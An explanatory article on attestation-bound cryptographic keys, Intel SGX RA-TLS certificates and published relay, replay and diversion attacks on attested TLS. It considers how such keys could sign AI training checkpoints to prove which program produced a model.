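# Attestation-bound keys in deployed systems, and what they teach about signing training checkpoints

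## How a key is tied to an attested environment

An attestation-bound key is a cryptographic key that comes with proof, generated by the processor, of which software presented it. Several commercially available chips can run a program in an isolated part of the machine, compute a fingerprint of the program, and sign a statement of that fingerprint, which others can check against the manufacturer's certificates. If the statement also includes a public key, anyone who later encounters that key, on a network connection or under a signature, can trace it to a particular program on genuine hardware. Cloud providers and device makers use these keys to protect connections to their servers and to send secrets to machines whose operators the sender does not trust. A newer idea is to use such a key to sign the saved states of an AI model during training, so that anyone who later receives the model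 can check which program produced it.

### Signatures, encryption and certificates

In public-key cryptography, the holder of a key pair keeps the private key, sk, secret and makes the public key, pk, available to everyone. The holder signs a message with sk, and anyone with pk can check the signature. Nobody without sk has a practical way to produce a signature that passes. Anyone can also use pk to encrypt a message that can only be decrypted with sk. A hash function H turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 32 or 48 bytes. In practice nobody can find two files with the same hash, so signing H(file) serves the same purpose as signing the file. A certificate is a signed statement about who holds a public key. Certificates form chains, in which a root key signs for an intermediate key, which signs for the next key down. Anyone who knows the root public key can check each certificate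 in turn, starting from the root.

None of this shows where sk is stored or which program is using it. As engineers noted in a 2026 draft for the IETF, the body that standardises internet protocols, an ordinary certificate establishes a server's identity but gives no assurance about the state of its software. A compromised server can still present a valid certificate.

### The environment and its measurement

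A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer whose memory and code the hardware shields from the machine's operator and other software. Some TEEs hold a single program, which Intel calls an enclave, and others hold a whole virtual machine, called a confidential VM. In ordinary cloud computing, the hypervisor (the software that runs many customers' virtual machines on one server) can read and change everything in a customer's memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes a design in which a small separate processor on the chip creates an encryption key for each virtual machine and never gives it to the hypervisor, while hardware checks on memory access detect swapped or replayed pages. The hypervisor can still switch the virtual machine off. The design also does not aim to stop invasive physical attacks, such as tapping the memory bus, so the customer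 still has to trust whoever houses the server.

Shielding alone does not tell an outsider what is running. For that the platform computes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the software and settings that it loads into the TEE. AMD's version builds it up page by page. For each page of initial memory the processor hashes a record made of the digest so far, the hash of the page's contents, its address, its type and its access permissions:

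d(next) = SHA-384(d(current), SHA-384(page), address, type, permissions)

Changing a single byte changes the final digest, as does loading the same code at different addresses or in a different order. A typical launch measurement covers the firmware, the operating system kernel, the small file system that the kernel starts from, the kernel's command line and the initial processor state. It leaves out everything loaded or changed after boot, including disks mounted later, code from the network and changes to the running state. This gap is large for AI training because training scripts and data are usually loaded after boot. The measurement covers them only if the measured code checks what it loads, for instance by comparing a disk's hash with a value fixed in advance.

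### The attestation key and the chain above it

The platform puts the measurement into a signed statement called attestation evidence. Intel calls this statement a quote, AWS an attestation document, and Apple an attestation bundle. It also lists firmware versions and settings, such as whether debugging is on, and has a field called report data that the software inside the TEE fills in. On AMD chips, this field is 64 bytes long.

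The attestation key signs the evidence. Asad and colleagues explain that an AMD chip derives this key from secrets fused into the silicon at manufacture and from its firmware versions. An intermediate AMD key certifies the attestation key, and AMD's root key certifies the intermediate one. Because the attestation key depends on the firmware versions, it changes after an update, and a verifier can reject evidence from firmware with known vulnerabilities. The verifier should also keep its own copy of the root key, since a network attacker could otherwise substitute a false one. Other vendors use similar hierarchies. The survey *SoK* (2022) found that most designs with signature-based attestation put a long-lived platform identity key above one or more attestation keys. This scheme depends on the attestation key staying secret, and researchers have stolen such keys.

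Large models train on graphics processors (GPUs), where the attestation evidence has more than one part. In the setup that *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) covers, a remote party has to check both an Intel quote for the virtual machine and a separate NVIDIA report for the GPU.

### Binding the key

The binding itself takes few steps.

1. Software inside the TEE generates a key pair (sk, pk) and keeps sk in protected memory.
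2. It computes H(pk) and requests evidence with H(pk) in the report data.
3. The platform assembles the evidence E = (measurement, H(pk), firmware versions, settings) and signs E with the attestation key.
4. The software hands out pk, E, the signature and the certificates.
5. The verifier, the party or program that checks the evidence, follows the certificates up to the root it already knows and checks the signature on E.
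6. The verifier compares the measurement with its reference values, the measurements it has been told to accept, and compares the versions and settings with its own policy.
7. The verifier hashes the pk it received and compares the result with the report data.

After that, whoever can sign with sk, or decrypt messages encrypted to pk, holds the private half of the key named in the evidence. Knauth, Steiner and colleagues used this procedure in *Integrating Intel SGX Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) to put Intel's evidence inside an ordinary web certificate, with a new key pair each time the program started. To commit to more than a key, the software writes everything into one document and places the document's hash in the report data. It often adds a nonce, a random number from the verifier, to show that the evidence is not an old copy.

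If pk is left out of the evidence, an attacker can pass off another machine's evidence as its own, even though every signature still checks. *Linking Remote Attestation to Secure Tunnel Endpoints* (Goldman, Perez and Sailer, 2006) describes this attack for an earlier technology, the security chips called TPMs. A client opens an encrypted connection to a server that an attacker controls and asks for attestation. The attacker forwards the request to a second machine, which runs the approved software and returns genuine evidence, and then passes that evidence back to the client. The client sees a valid certificate for the connection and valid evidence for the software, but cannot tell that they come from different machines. Sending the request through the encrypted connection does not prevent this, and neither does a nonce, because the second machine will answer a fresh challenge. The paper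 proposes measuring the connection's public key into the evidence. The forwarded evidence then names the second machine's key, which does not match the key for the attacker's connection.

### What the signature does and does not establish

People tend to summarise a successful check as "the key belongs to the approved program". That phrase runs together three claims:

- the measured software presented this key;
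- the private half has never left the TEE;
- the software uses the key only for its stated purpose.

The signature on the evidence supports only the claim that the measured software presented the key. The platform signs whatever bytes the software puts in the report data and never inspects a private key, so a program could submit the hash of a public key whose private half is stored on someone's laptop. The measurement also describes the software only as it was at launch. Asad and colleagues point out that an attacker who exploits the software before it requests evidence can make it commit to a key of the attacker's choosing without changing the measurement.

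The private key sk stays inside the enclave only if the measured code never releases it and the hardware's protections work. A program that writes its key to a log gets evidence just as valid as that of a program that keeps its key secret. For assurance that their key never leaves the enclave, Knauth and colleagues refer interested parties to the source code. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) raises the same worry about user data, which untrusted code in an enclave might copy out. Even careful code can leak the key through side channels such as timing or shared processor caches.

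The code also determines what a key is used for. One checkpoint-signing program might sign only the weights it has just computed, while another signs any file the operator gives it. Both can obtain flawless attestation evidence for their keys, but a signature from the second is little evidence that the file came from training.

Hardware security modules, devices built to store keys and compute with them, make a useful contrast. Fiset, Ounsworth and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Encoding for Hardware Security Modules*, draft a format with separate entries for each key: whether the device generated it or imported it, whether anyone can export it, whether that was ever possible, and which operations it may perform. A key can pass on one entry and fail on another. The evidence from a TEE has no such entries for a key in the report data, and the verifier must work out the answers from the code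 behind the measurement. (With a security module the verifier still has to believe the vendor's firmware, but the firmware at least tracks these properties.)

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) states that "attestation proves code identity, not benignity". A measurement identifies known-good code only when it can be traced to audited source that others can rebuild byte for byte, and a stray timestamp in the compiled file is enough to break the match. Outsiders cannot rebuild proprietary code, so, as Imamura (2026) observes in *Attestable Audit*, the verifier learns only that something with a given measurement is running and has to trust whoever supplied the reference value. Imamura proposes running both the build and a set of automated audits inside TEEs, and linking their results through a hash of the private source code. AI companies seldom publish their training code, so the proprietary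 case is probably the one that matters for checkpoints.

### Who checks, and who relies on the result

The standard vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023; IETF RFC 9334). The attester produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises the evidence and issues an attestation result. The relying party uses that result to make decisions, such as whether to send data. One organisation may play several of these roles, and the relying party often does its own verifying.

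When the verifier and the relying party are separate, either the attester or the relying party must obtain the verifier's result. In the passport pattern, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a result, and shows that result to any number of relying parties. In the background-check pattern, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result. With the passport pattern, the relying party needs to trust only the verifier's signature, so it doesn't have to handle each manufacturer's format and root key. However, the result may be out of date, because the attester could have been compromised after the verifier issued it.

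RFC 9334 gives three ways to judge freshness, the assurance that evidence describes the present state. The attester can sign a timestamp, but this needs a trustworthy clock, which many TEEs lack. It can include a nonce, but the verifier must be present to send one. Or it can include the latest identifier from a central service that distributes a new one each period. RFC 9334 also cautions that a nonce shows that the attester signed after receiving it, but the signed values may be much older.

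### Three jobs for a bound key

A bound key can authenticate a live connection. *Separate but Together*, by Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues, states that the client needs a guarantee that the channel ends inside the TEE. This is the more forgiving case because the client is present and can send a nonce, and the key can disappear when the server restarts. With the usual modern key exchange, a thief who later obtains sk can impersonate the server but cannot decrypt past sessions.

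Another use of the key pair is to receive encrypted data. In a machine learning example from RFC 9334, a manufacturer wants to run its model on customers' devices without letting the customers see it. The manufacturer's service checks a device's evidence and then releases the model, or the key to an encrypted copy already on the device. The service decides once and cannot undo the release, so if it encrypts the model or decryption key to pk and sk later leaks, anyone who kept the ciphertext can decrypt it.

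The remaining job is to sign data that people will keep for years. Someone may check the signature long after the TEE has shut down and can no longer respond to a nonce. If sk leaks in the meantime, whoever obtains it can sign forgeries, and without an independent record of dates, the checker cannot tell genuine signatures from forged ones. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) outlines a training scheme of this type from the company EQTY. Hardware keys in the processor and GPU sign a record of the initial software and a session key, and the session key signs the data and code that arrive later. If the training run passes an auditor's check, the session key can also sign a certificate confirming this.

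### Checkpoints and their signatures

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one step of training, often with the optimizer state (the running statistics that the weight-adjusting procedure keeps on each weight). *LLMTailor* (2026) describes checkpointing as the main safeguard against failures in large training runs, because the system can resume from the latest copy. *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) cites the training of Llama 3 405B, which ran for 54 days on 16,000 GPUs with a failure every 2.8 hours. Engineers also return to older checkpoints when training becomes unstable, and some uses require a new checkpoint at every step.

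Training checkpoints are awkward to sign. For a model with 13 billion parameters, Maurya and colleagues count 25 GB of weights and 148 GB of optimizer state, plus random seeds and configuration, spread over 204 files. The usual solution is to list a hash for each file in a manifest and sign the manifest. A recipient who gets only the weights can then check those files without the rest.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, distinguishes claims of integrity (this model has this hash), provenance (this process made it from these inputs) and other properties, such as a test score. Each claim ends in some version of "as attested by identity A". Normally A is a company or an employee, and the signature shows that somebody with access to the company's key approved these bytes. With an attestation-bound key, A is a program with a known measurement.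 If that program signs only what it has trained itself, and records its inputs, the signature can support a claim of provenance without relying on the developer's word.

The Coalition for Secure AI warns that a claim made at the end of training differs from the same claim made at publication, because an insider may have altered the model in between. A key inside the training environment could sign each checkpoint before it reaches any storage that an insider can write to.

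## Intel SGX RA-TLS certificates

RA-TLS is a method for checking which program is at the other end of an encrypted connection, using an ordinary certificate with some extra fields. Knauth and colleagues at Intel published it in 2018 and revised it in 2019. They designed it for SGX (Software Guard Extensions), the processor feature from 2015 that provides Intel's enclaves. The connections use TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind secure web pages. Each connection opens with a handshake, in which the server sends a certificate for its public key, proves that it holds the matching private key, and agrees on session keys with the client.

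Intel's SGX development kit already supported remote attestation, but its protocol ended with a secret shared by the enclave and the client, and developers had to build a secure channel on top of it. Knauth and colleagues wanted to avoid home-made channels, since researchers still occasionally find subtle flaws even in TLS, which dates from 1995. They also decided against adding new messages to the handshake, because that would have required changes to every TLS library. Standard X.509 certificates can carry extra fields, called extensions, and TLS libraries let an application supply its own function for checking a certificate. RA-TLS relies on these two features and leaves TLS unchanged. The team wrote prototypes for the OpenSSL, wolfSSL and mbedTLS libraries.

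### Making the certificate

The server's end of the TLS connection is inside the enclave. Before accepting any clients, the enclave prepares its certificate:

1. It generates a key pair (sk, pk).
2. It puts H(pk) in the report data and asks the processor for a report, a preliminary form of the evidence that only enclaves on the same machine can check.
3. It passes the report to the quoting enclave, a system enclave on the same machine. The quoting enclave checks the report and signs it with the attestation key, which produces the quote.
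4. It collects the other documents that a client needs in order to check the quote.
5. It writes an X.509 certificate for pk, adds the evidence as extensions, and signs the certificate with sk.

Anyone can make a self-signed certificate, so by itself it proves very little. In RA-TLS, the trust comes from the quote, which chains to Intel's root key.

The enclave can mark an extension as critical, which requires any client that doesn't recognise it to end the connection. Knauth and colleagues recommend this when all the clients are SGX-aware. A server with older clients has to leave the extension non-critical, and those clients may still warn about the self-signed certificate.

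### EPID and ECDSA evidence

The contents of the extensions depend on which of Intel's two attestation schemes the platform uses. The older scheme, EPID (Enhanced Privacy ID), was meant for personal computers. Each machine in a group has its own private key, but a single public key checks all their signatures, so a signature shows that it came from a genuine machine without revealing which one. Intel did not publish the group public keys. Someone had to send each quote to the Intel Attestation Service, which replied with a signed verdict. An EPID certificate therefore contains:

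- the service's report, which includes a copy of the enclave's data;
- Intel's signature on the report;
- the certificate for the key that made this signature.

The client needs to have Intel's root certificate already. This is the passport pattern of RFC 9334.

The later scheme takes its name from ECDSA, a standard signature algorithm, and was built for data centres. The quoting enclave generates its own attestation key, and a companion enclave certifies that key with the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which is unique to the processor or platform. Intel issues a certificate for the PCK, and clients can do the rest of the checking themselves. An ECDSA certificate contains:

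- the quote;
- the TCB info, a signed summary of Intel's security updates and of the versions that Intel considers insecure (TCB stands for trusted computing base, the parts of a platform that a user has to trust);
- the certificates for checking the signature on the TCB info;
- the PCK certificate and the chain from it to Intel's root;
- revocation lists, in which Intel names keys that are no longer trustworthy;
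- the current identity of Intel's quoting enclave, including its measurement and security version.

The attestation evidence makes the certificate large. Knauth and colleagues report about 1,100 bytes for a typical web certificate, about 6,200 for RA-TLS with EPID, and at least 11,000 with ECDSA. For a server that opens many short connections, the certificate makes up most of the handshake traffic. Some TLS libraries also have fixed buffers that are too small for it. Compression reduces the size by about half, and clients can fetch the slow-changing documents separately and cache them. For checkpoints, 11 kilobytes is negligible next to tens of gigabytes of weights. A checkpoint signer would do better to include every document, since someone checking the signature years later may not be able to find them elsewhere.

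### The client's checks

With ECDSA evidence, the client works through these steps during or just after the handshake:

1. It follows the signatures from the quote to the PCK certificate and on to Intel's root key.
2. It confirms that Intel has not revoked any key in the chain.
3. It confirms that the quoting enclave comes from a suitable source and is up to date.
4. It compares the platform's versions with the TCB info and decides whether they are acceptable.
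5. It hashes the public key in the certificate and compares the result with the report data.
6. It compares the enclave's identity, the values MRENCLAVE and MRSIGNER, with the values it expects.

With EPID, two signature checks replace the first four steps. The client checks the signing certificate against Intel's root certificate, checks the report against the signing certificate, and reads Intel's verdict.

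MRENCLAVE, SGX's measurement of an enclave, is a hash of the log of every step in building and initialising it, so each new version of the program has a different value (Intel, 2016). MRSIGNER is a hash of the public key of whoever signed the enclave before distribution, normally the developer, so it is the same for every enclave signed with that key. *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing*, Intel's original paper on the subject, describes MRSIGNER as the identity of an authority over the enclave.

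A client that requires a particular MRENCLAVE accepts exactly one build and needs a new reference value after each update. If it checks only MRSIGNER, it accepts updates automatically, along with anything else the developer signs. To limit this, the developer also gives each enclave a product number and a security version, and the client can require a minimum version. MRSIGNER is usually enough for a company connecting to its own servers. Outsiders who want to verify checkpoint signatures without trusting the developer would need to check MRENCLAVE, because the developer could sign a second enclave that signs any file.

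Knauth and colleagues leave the identity check to the application. In their sample client, the library verifies the evidence during the handshake, and the application compares MRENCLAVE afterwards. If the programmer forgets the comparison, the client accepts any genuine enclave, including one that an attacker wrote. Gramine, a framework for running applications in SGX enclaves, makes this mistake harder to make. According to Gramine's *Attestation and Secret Provisioning*, the user must explicitly set MRENCLAVE, MRSIGNER, the product number and the minimum version, although each can be set to "any".

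### A new key at every start

An RA-TLS enclave never writes sk to disk. Knauth and colleagues note that generating a key at each start takes little computation and that a key held only in memory is less exposed. Keeping the key off disk also avoids rollback. The operating system controls the disk and could give the enclave an old copy of a stored file, which the enclave would have to detect. For long-running services, they suggest replacing the key periodically, with a new quote each time.

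An enclave that needs to keep a key can seal it by encrypting it under a key that the processor derives from its fused secrets and the enclave's identity. The developer chooses whether that identity is MRENCLAVE or MRSIGNER. With MRENCLAVE, only the same build on the same machine can recover the sealed key, so the enclave loses access to it after a software update. With MRSIGNER, other enclaves from the same developer can recover it, including enclaves for different applications. Intel's simplified sealing function uses MRSIGNER by default. A developer who sealed a checkpoint-signing key this way could write another enclave that extracts it.

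There is an argument for keeping the key, however. IETF's *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (2026) recommended that, where a connection relies on attestation alone, the key should persist in the TEE so that applications can recognise the same peer from one session to the next. (According to Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, the draft's authors withdrew it in July 2026, after the discovery of relay attacks on its design.)

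Training runs restart often. At the failure rate of the Llama 3 405B run, a signing enclave that restarted with a new key after each failure would have used about 460 keys over 54 days. The certificates would take up only around 5 megabytes, but the developer would have to keep them all, along with a record of which checkpoints each key signed. In return, a thief who stole one key could pass off forged checkpoints only for the few hours of training that key covered, provided the record was trustworthy.

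### Old evidence and missing clocks

In a typical SGX attestation, the client sends a nonce and the enclave produces its evidence in response. An RA-TLS enclave instead produces its quote when it creates the key and sends the same quote to every client. TLS has its own nonces to prevent replay attacks, but they don't show how old the quote is, so Knauth and colleagues rely on timestamps. Under EPID, Intel's report includes a timestamp, and under ECDSA, the TCB info and revocation lists have validity periods, so a client can reject evidence that it considers too old. They also recommend short-lived certificates, which the enclave can easily replace because it signs them itself. If Intel revokes an EPID platform, its enclaves cannot get a new report, and clients stop accepting them once their certificates expire. However, *Standardization of Attested TLS Protocols* (Sardar, 2025) lists freshness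 among the goals that a later version of RA-TLS fails to meet in formal analysis.

The revocation lists are a weak point because the server supplies them. An attacker who has broken a platform can keep sending the last lists issued before Intel revoked the platform, and the signatures on those lists remain valid. Knauth and colleagues advise clients to fetch the lists themselves at suitable intervals. A client must still know the date to tell whether a list has expired. An ordinary client can check its computer's clock, but a client running in an enclave has no trusted source of time, because the clock belongs to the operating system, which SGX treats as a possible attacker.

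A similar problem later affected the TCB info, even for clients with good clocks. Beekman (2025) explains in *Act now* that Intel keeps several versions of the TCB info valid at once and that a client relying on Intel's root key alone could not tell them apart. This mattered little while the versions were at most six weeks apart. But after the security update of March 2024, Intel kept an outdated version valid for up to six months, and after the update of November 2024, for twelve. A cloud provider could leave a publicly known vulnerability unpatched for a year without its customers being able to tell. Beekman's company, Fortanix, raised the problem with Intel in September 2024, and in April 2025 Intel began publishing signed numbers that put the versions in order. Clients have to check these numbers, and many will need a software update to do so.

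Strict date checks create the opposite problem by rejecting good evidence once it expires. In 2025 Jun Kimura, whose company checks the validity period of every document, asked on Intel's forum about the certificate for signing TCB info, which was due to expire on 21 May. Intel issued a replacement, which solved the problem for live connections because servers could send newer documents. But a checkpoint signature from 2024 would still come with the 2024 documents. Anyone checking it after those documents expire has to determine whether they were valid at the time of signing, and needs independent evidence of when the checkpoint was signed.

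Some current software, such as Gramine, departs from the 2018 advice on dates. Gramine's certificates are valid by default from the start of 2001 to the end of 2030, so the validity period doesn't indicate the quote's age. Gramine does follow the advice on fetching documents separately. Its clients check quotes against a local cache that they refresh from Intel.

### The missing domain name

A certificate authority normally vouches that a public key belongs to a particular domain name. An RA-TLS certificate instead tells the client that it has reached an enclave running a certain program, but not whose enclave it is. Knauth and colleagues propose having a certificate authority sign the extended certificate, using the automated protocols that already issue web certificates. The server could instead sign the certificate itself with an intermediate authority's key, but it would then have a far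 more valuable key to protect.

Engineers working on newer protocols now tend to require the name. In *Properties and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel Protocols*, a draft for an IETF working group, Mihalcea (2026) asks that attestation complement ordinary authentication instead of replacing it. One reason is diversion, in which an attacker steers the client to a different machine.

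Checkpoint signatures have the same gap. If a developer published its training program, anyone with suitable hardware could run it on other data and obtain equally valid evidence for the results. A recipient who wants to know that a model came from a particular company also needs that company's ordinary signature.

### Frameworks and a common format

Several open-source projects adopted RA-TLS but implemented it differently. Cen and Middleton's *Unifying Remote Attestation Protocol Implementations* names four that support it: Gramine, RATS-TLS, Open Enclave Attested TLS and SGX SDK Attested TLS. The original paper had not specified the identifying number for the extension that holds the quote, the types of quote allowed, or exactly how to hash the public key. Each project made its own choices, so a client from one could not check a certificate from another. New kinds of TEE, such as Intel's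 TDX for whole virtual machines, added further quote formats.

Cen and Middleton worked on a common format through the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group under the Linux Foundation. It uses an extension from a standard for device attestation, the Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2024). A numeric tag in the extension indicates the type of evidence, so the same field can hold quotes from different TEEs. (The standard is still changing: a Trusted Computing Group draft of version 1.3 was out for public review in July 2026.)

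The common format also changes the binding. The enclave first writes a list of claims, C, and puts H(C) in the report data instead of H(pk). Gramine's *Introduction to SGX* describes the evidence as the quote, the hash of the public key and an optional nonce. The client now has two comparisons to make:

H(C) = report data, and H(pk) = the key hash in C

This adds one step but leaves room for other claims. A training program could include a hash of its configuration or dataset, and the same quote would bind that hash to the signing key.

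Cen and Middleton report that Gramine and RATS-TLS have finished their implementations. Gramine's certificates contain both the new extension and the old one, which the project plans to drop. At least one recent system defines its own extensions instead of using this format.

### RA-TLS after EPID

The half of the original design that relied on EPID is now obsolete. Intel's *SGX Attestation Service Utilizing EPID* says the company shut down the service on 2 April 2025 because many of the products that relied on EPID had passed the end of their support and newer ones work only with ECDSA. Gramine (2025) removed EPID in version 1.9 that June, and Intel has since removed it from its own development kit. Around 2022, Intel had also stopped including SGX in processors for personal computers, where EPID's anonymity had been useful, and introduced it in server processors.

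After the shutdown, a client with Intel's root certificate can still check the signature on an old EPID report, because the report is a complete signed document. But a bare EPID quote that nobody sent to the service in time is now practically useless to outsiders, because Intel never published the keys for checking it. Archived checkpoint signatures should not depend on a vendor's online service, or the developer should at least obtain and store the service's signed response while the service is available.

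The basic design is still used on newer hardware. COCOON, a computing network whose payments run on the TON blockchain, applies it to TDX virtual machines. COCOON's *RA-TLS (Remote Attestation over TLS)* describes how a worker machine and the proxy that passes it requests each present a certificate with a quote and check the other's. The certificates last one day, so the evidence can be up to a day old. COCOON's engineers considered making a new quote for every connection, but this would have added about 50 milliseconds each time and been harder to implement than extensions in a reusable certificate. TDX quotes have no timestamp because the hardware has no access to the current time, so COCOON ties certificate creation to the time on the blockchain, and the machines compare clocks while they communicate.

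Intel's own software also uses attested TLS. Mihalcea's draft cites the migration of TDX virtual machines between servers, in which agents on the two servers set up an attested TLS connection before moving the data.

*PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) extends the SGX version to cover the ordinary application outside the enclave that calls the code inside it. A malicious application can feed a genuine enclave false inputs or call its functions in the wrong order, and the quote will still be valid. PRA-TLS adds a background program that measures the calling application at runtime, and the enclave includes the result in its certificate. However, clients must now trust the Linux kernel, which SGX was meant to make unnecessary. A small enclave that only signs checkpoints while the training runs outside it would also be vulnerable to a malicious caller, since anyone in control of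 the training process could choose the weights that it signs.

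## Replay, diversion and relay attacks on attested TLS

RA-TLS is one form of attested TLS, in which at least one side of a TLS connection also proves what software it is running. The client needs to know that this evidence is up to date and that it describes the machine at the other end of the connection. Since 2024, Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and a changing group of co-authors have shown that many designs fail to guarantee one or the other. Their main tool is ProVerif, a program that analyses security protocols mathematically. It treats encryption, signatures and hashes as unbreakable, gives the attacker full control of the network, and searches for any sequence of messages that violates a stated goal. The analyst decides in advance which secret keys the attacker may also have.

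The group found three kinds of attack, which differ in what the attacker must already hold.

| Attack | The client's mistake | What the attacker must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | It takes old evidence as a description of the present | The old evidence, and use of the private key that matches it |
| Diversion | It reaches a different machine that also produces acceptable evidence | The attestation key of any accepted machine, or a machine that runs the approved software |
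| Relay | It accepts genuine evidence from a machine that the evidence does not describe | The private key that matches the evidence or, in weaker designs, only a connection to the genuine machine |

### Replay

*Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* (Sardar, 2026) describes replay as the use of old evidence whose claims no longer match the machine's state. Under RA-TLS, a copy of the evidence is useless by itself, because the evidence is bound to pk and completing the handshake requires sk. A realistic attacker has either copied sk or taken over the attested program after launch, which the quote does not show.

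*Towards Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, Niemi and colleagues, 2024) checked a formal model of TLS 1.3, then examined versions with attestation. In the same year, Sardar told the Linux Plumbers Conference that RA-TLS was vulnerable to replay. Sardar (2025) attributes this to evidence that is not fresh for each session. Knauth and colleagues had accepted this limitation when they chose to rely on expiry dates, so the 2024 analysis mostly described a known compromise more precisely.

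A nonce prevents replay if the client supplies it. If the attester chooses its own nonce, it can prepare evidence in advance and present it after its state has changed. Meta's Private Processing runs AI features on WhatsApp messages inside confidential VMs. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) found that, before the audit, the server's attestation reports contained neither a timestamp nor a client nonce. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp*, the server now creates a new key pair, report and certificate for every request, and includes a nonce from the client's first message.

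### Diversion and the loss of server authentication

For a diversion attack, Sardar assumes the attacker controls the network and has stolen the attestation key of one machine, anywhere in the world. The attacker can use that key to sign evidence that the approved software is running while actually running something else. The client thinks it has connected to its cloud provider, receives evidence that passes every check, and sends its data to the attacker.

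Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) point out in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that an attacker can also redirect clients to any server that runs the same software in a TEE. This version is milder because the approved program still receives the data. But the client hasn't chosen the server's operator or location, and location matters where the law requires data to stay in a particular country. The operator may also have physical access to the machine.

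*Identity Crisis*, an AsiaCCS paper, traces both versions to the decision to replace the server's ordinary certificate with attestation evidence. RA-TLS and TLS-a, a draft IETF protocol that produces evidence during the handshake, both do this. They sign the handshake with an ephemeral key that the TEE recently generated for itself, instead of a long-term key certified for the server's domain name. The client therefore cannot tell the intended server from any other machine running the same program.

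Sardar (2025), in *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing*, sets out the ProVerif model. The attacker may exploit weak cryptographic settings and may steal the server's long-term key or an attestation key. The model assumes that measurements are accurate, that the client has the right reference values, and that the software does not change after the platform measures it. The goals fall into three groups:

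- the usual goals of TLS, above all server authentication;
- the integrity and freshness of the evidence;
- goals for the combination, namely that nobody can use the evidence in another session, and that the server that authenticated itself is the one that produced the evidence.

Sardar (2025) reported the results for TLS-a and the interoperable version of RA-TLS to the IETF. Both protocols kept the evidence intact and the relevant keys secret. TLS-a also ensured that the evidence was fresh, but RA-TLS did not. Neither protocol achieved server authentication or tied the evidence to any of the connection's secrets.

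When a key is stolen, a client that relies on attestation alone is worse off than one using ordinary TLS. A TLS key stolen from an unrelated server does not help anyone impersonate a bank's website, but a stolen attestation key would let its holder impersonate any RA-TLS server whose clients accept that type of hardware. Sardar and colleagues go further and say that one compromised TEE could break the security of all attested TLS connections, but that holds only where the client makes no other check of the server's identity.

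Sardar, like Mihalcea, proposes keeping the ordinary certificate and adding the evidence to it. This is awkward within the handshake because the message that carries the server's signature has no room for a second signature. A client could instead check a unique hardware identifier in the evidence, but it would need a trustworthy list of the provider's machines, which normally only the provider can supply.

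### Relay and CVE-2026-33697

In a relay attack, the attacker presents a genuine TEE's evidence as its own, as in the attack Goldman and colleagues described in 2006. Designers put H(pk) in the evidence to prevent this. In a paper accepted for ESORICS 2026, Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet examined how far such bindings protect a connection, including after sk leaks.

In the TLS 1.3 handshake, the client sends g^x and the server sends g^y. Each side keeps its exponent secret, and both derive the encryption keys from g^xy. The server uses its private key sk only to sign the messages exchanged so far. A thief with sk can therefore choose a new exponent z, send g^z to the client, and sign the handshake. The client checks the signature against the public key pk, finds pk in genuine evidence, and encrypts its data with keys derived from g^xz, which the thief also knows. A nonce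 does not prevent this if the server uses the same signing key for many connections, because the thief can forward the nonce to the genuine machine and get back fresh evidence for pk.

The researchers expressed the missing property as a condition on every piece of evidence ev and any two session secrets s and s′:

(client accepts ev in a session with s) and (server issues ev in a session with s′) ⟹ s = s′

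*Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) tested this for three secrets: g^xy itself (goal G1), the key that protects the client's handshake messages (G2), and the key that protects its application data (G3). It proved that G3 implies G2 and that G2 implies G1. It then tried seven choices for the report data. Four were single values: the client's TLS nonce, a separate attestation nonce, the server's public key, and the early exporter, a value computed from the client's first message. The other three were combinations of these. The paper reported that all seven failed G1, and therefore G2 and G3 as well.

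The failure is more serious when the report data contains only a nonce, because the attacker then needs no stolen key. *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) shows that the attacker can forward the nonce and return the evidence. If the report data includes the server's public key, the attacker also needs sk.

The published vulnerability belongs to the second group. It affects Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads in confidential VMs, whose evidence contained a nonce and the server's ephemeral public key. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the evidence was tied to this key but not to the TLS channel. The flaw affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel hardware, and a complete redesign in version 0.7.0 did not remove it. When the entry appeared in March 2026, there was no patch or complete workaround.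 Its severity is 7.5 out of 10, although Cocos AI's own advisory gave it 7.8.

NVD lists physical access, side channels and attacks on speculative execution as ways to extract the key. Sardar and colleagues later added poor randomness, because the software may generate a predictable or repeated sk if someone has cloned the virtual machine or if the random number generator is faulty. They cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, in which an instruction could return insufficiently random values while reporting success. They do not claim that this flaw has compromised any attested TLS product.

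They also compare the 7.5 score with the lower scores of several hardware attacks on TEEs, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because a relay attack on Cocos AI would often have to start with such a hardware attack.

### The other products

The same analysis named several other systems that attest during the handshake. The table gives their position in autumn 2026.

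| System | Binding that the researchers criticised | What its makers did |
|---|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Nonce and public key | Acknowledged the attack in February; published three advisories |
| Contrast, from Edgeless Systems | Nonce and public key | Published two advisories; still on the researchers' list of vulnerable systems in September |
| Confidential Computing Consortium prototype | Nonce and public key | Archived the code in July |
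| Meta's Private Processing | Client's TLS nonce | Revised the specification to include the public key; still on the list in September |
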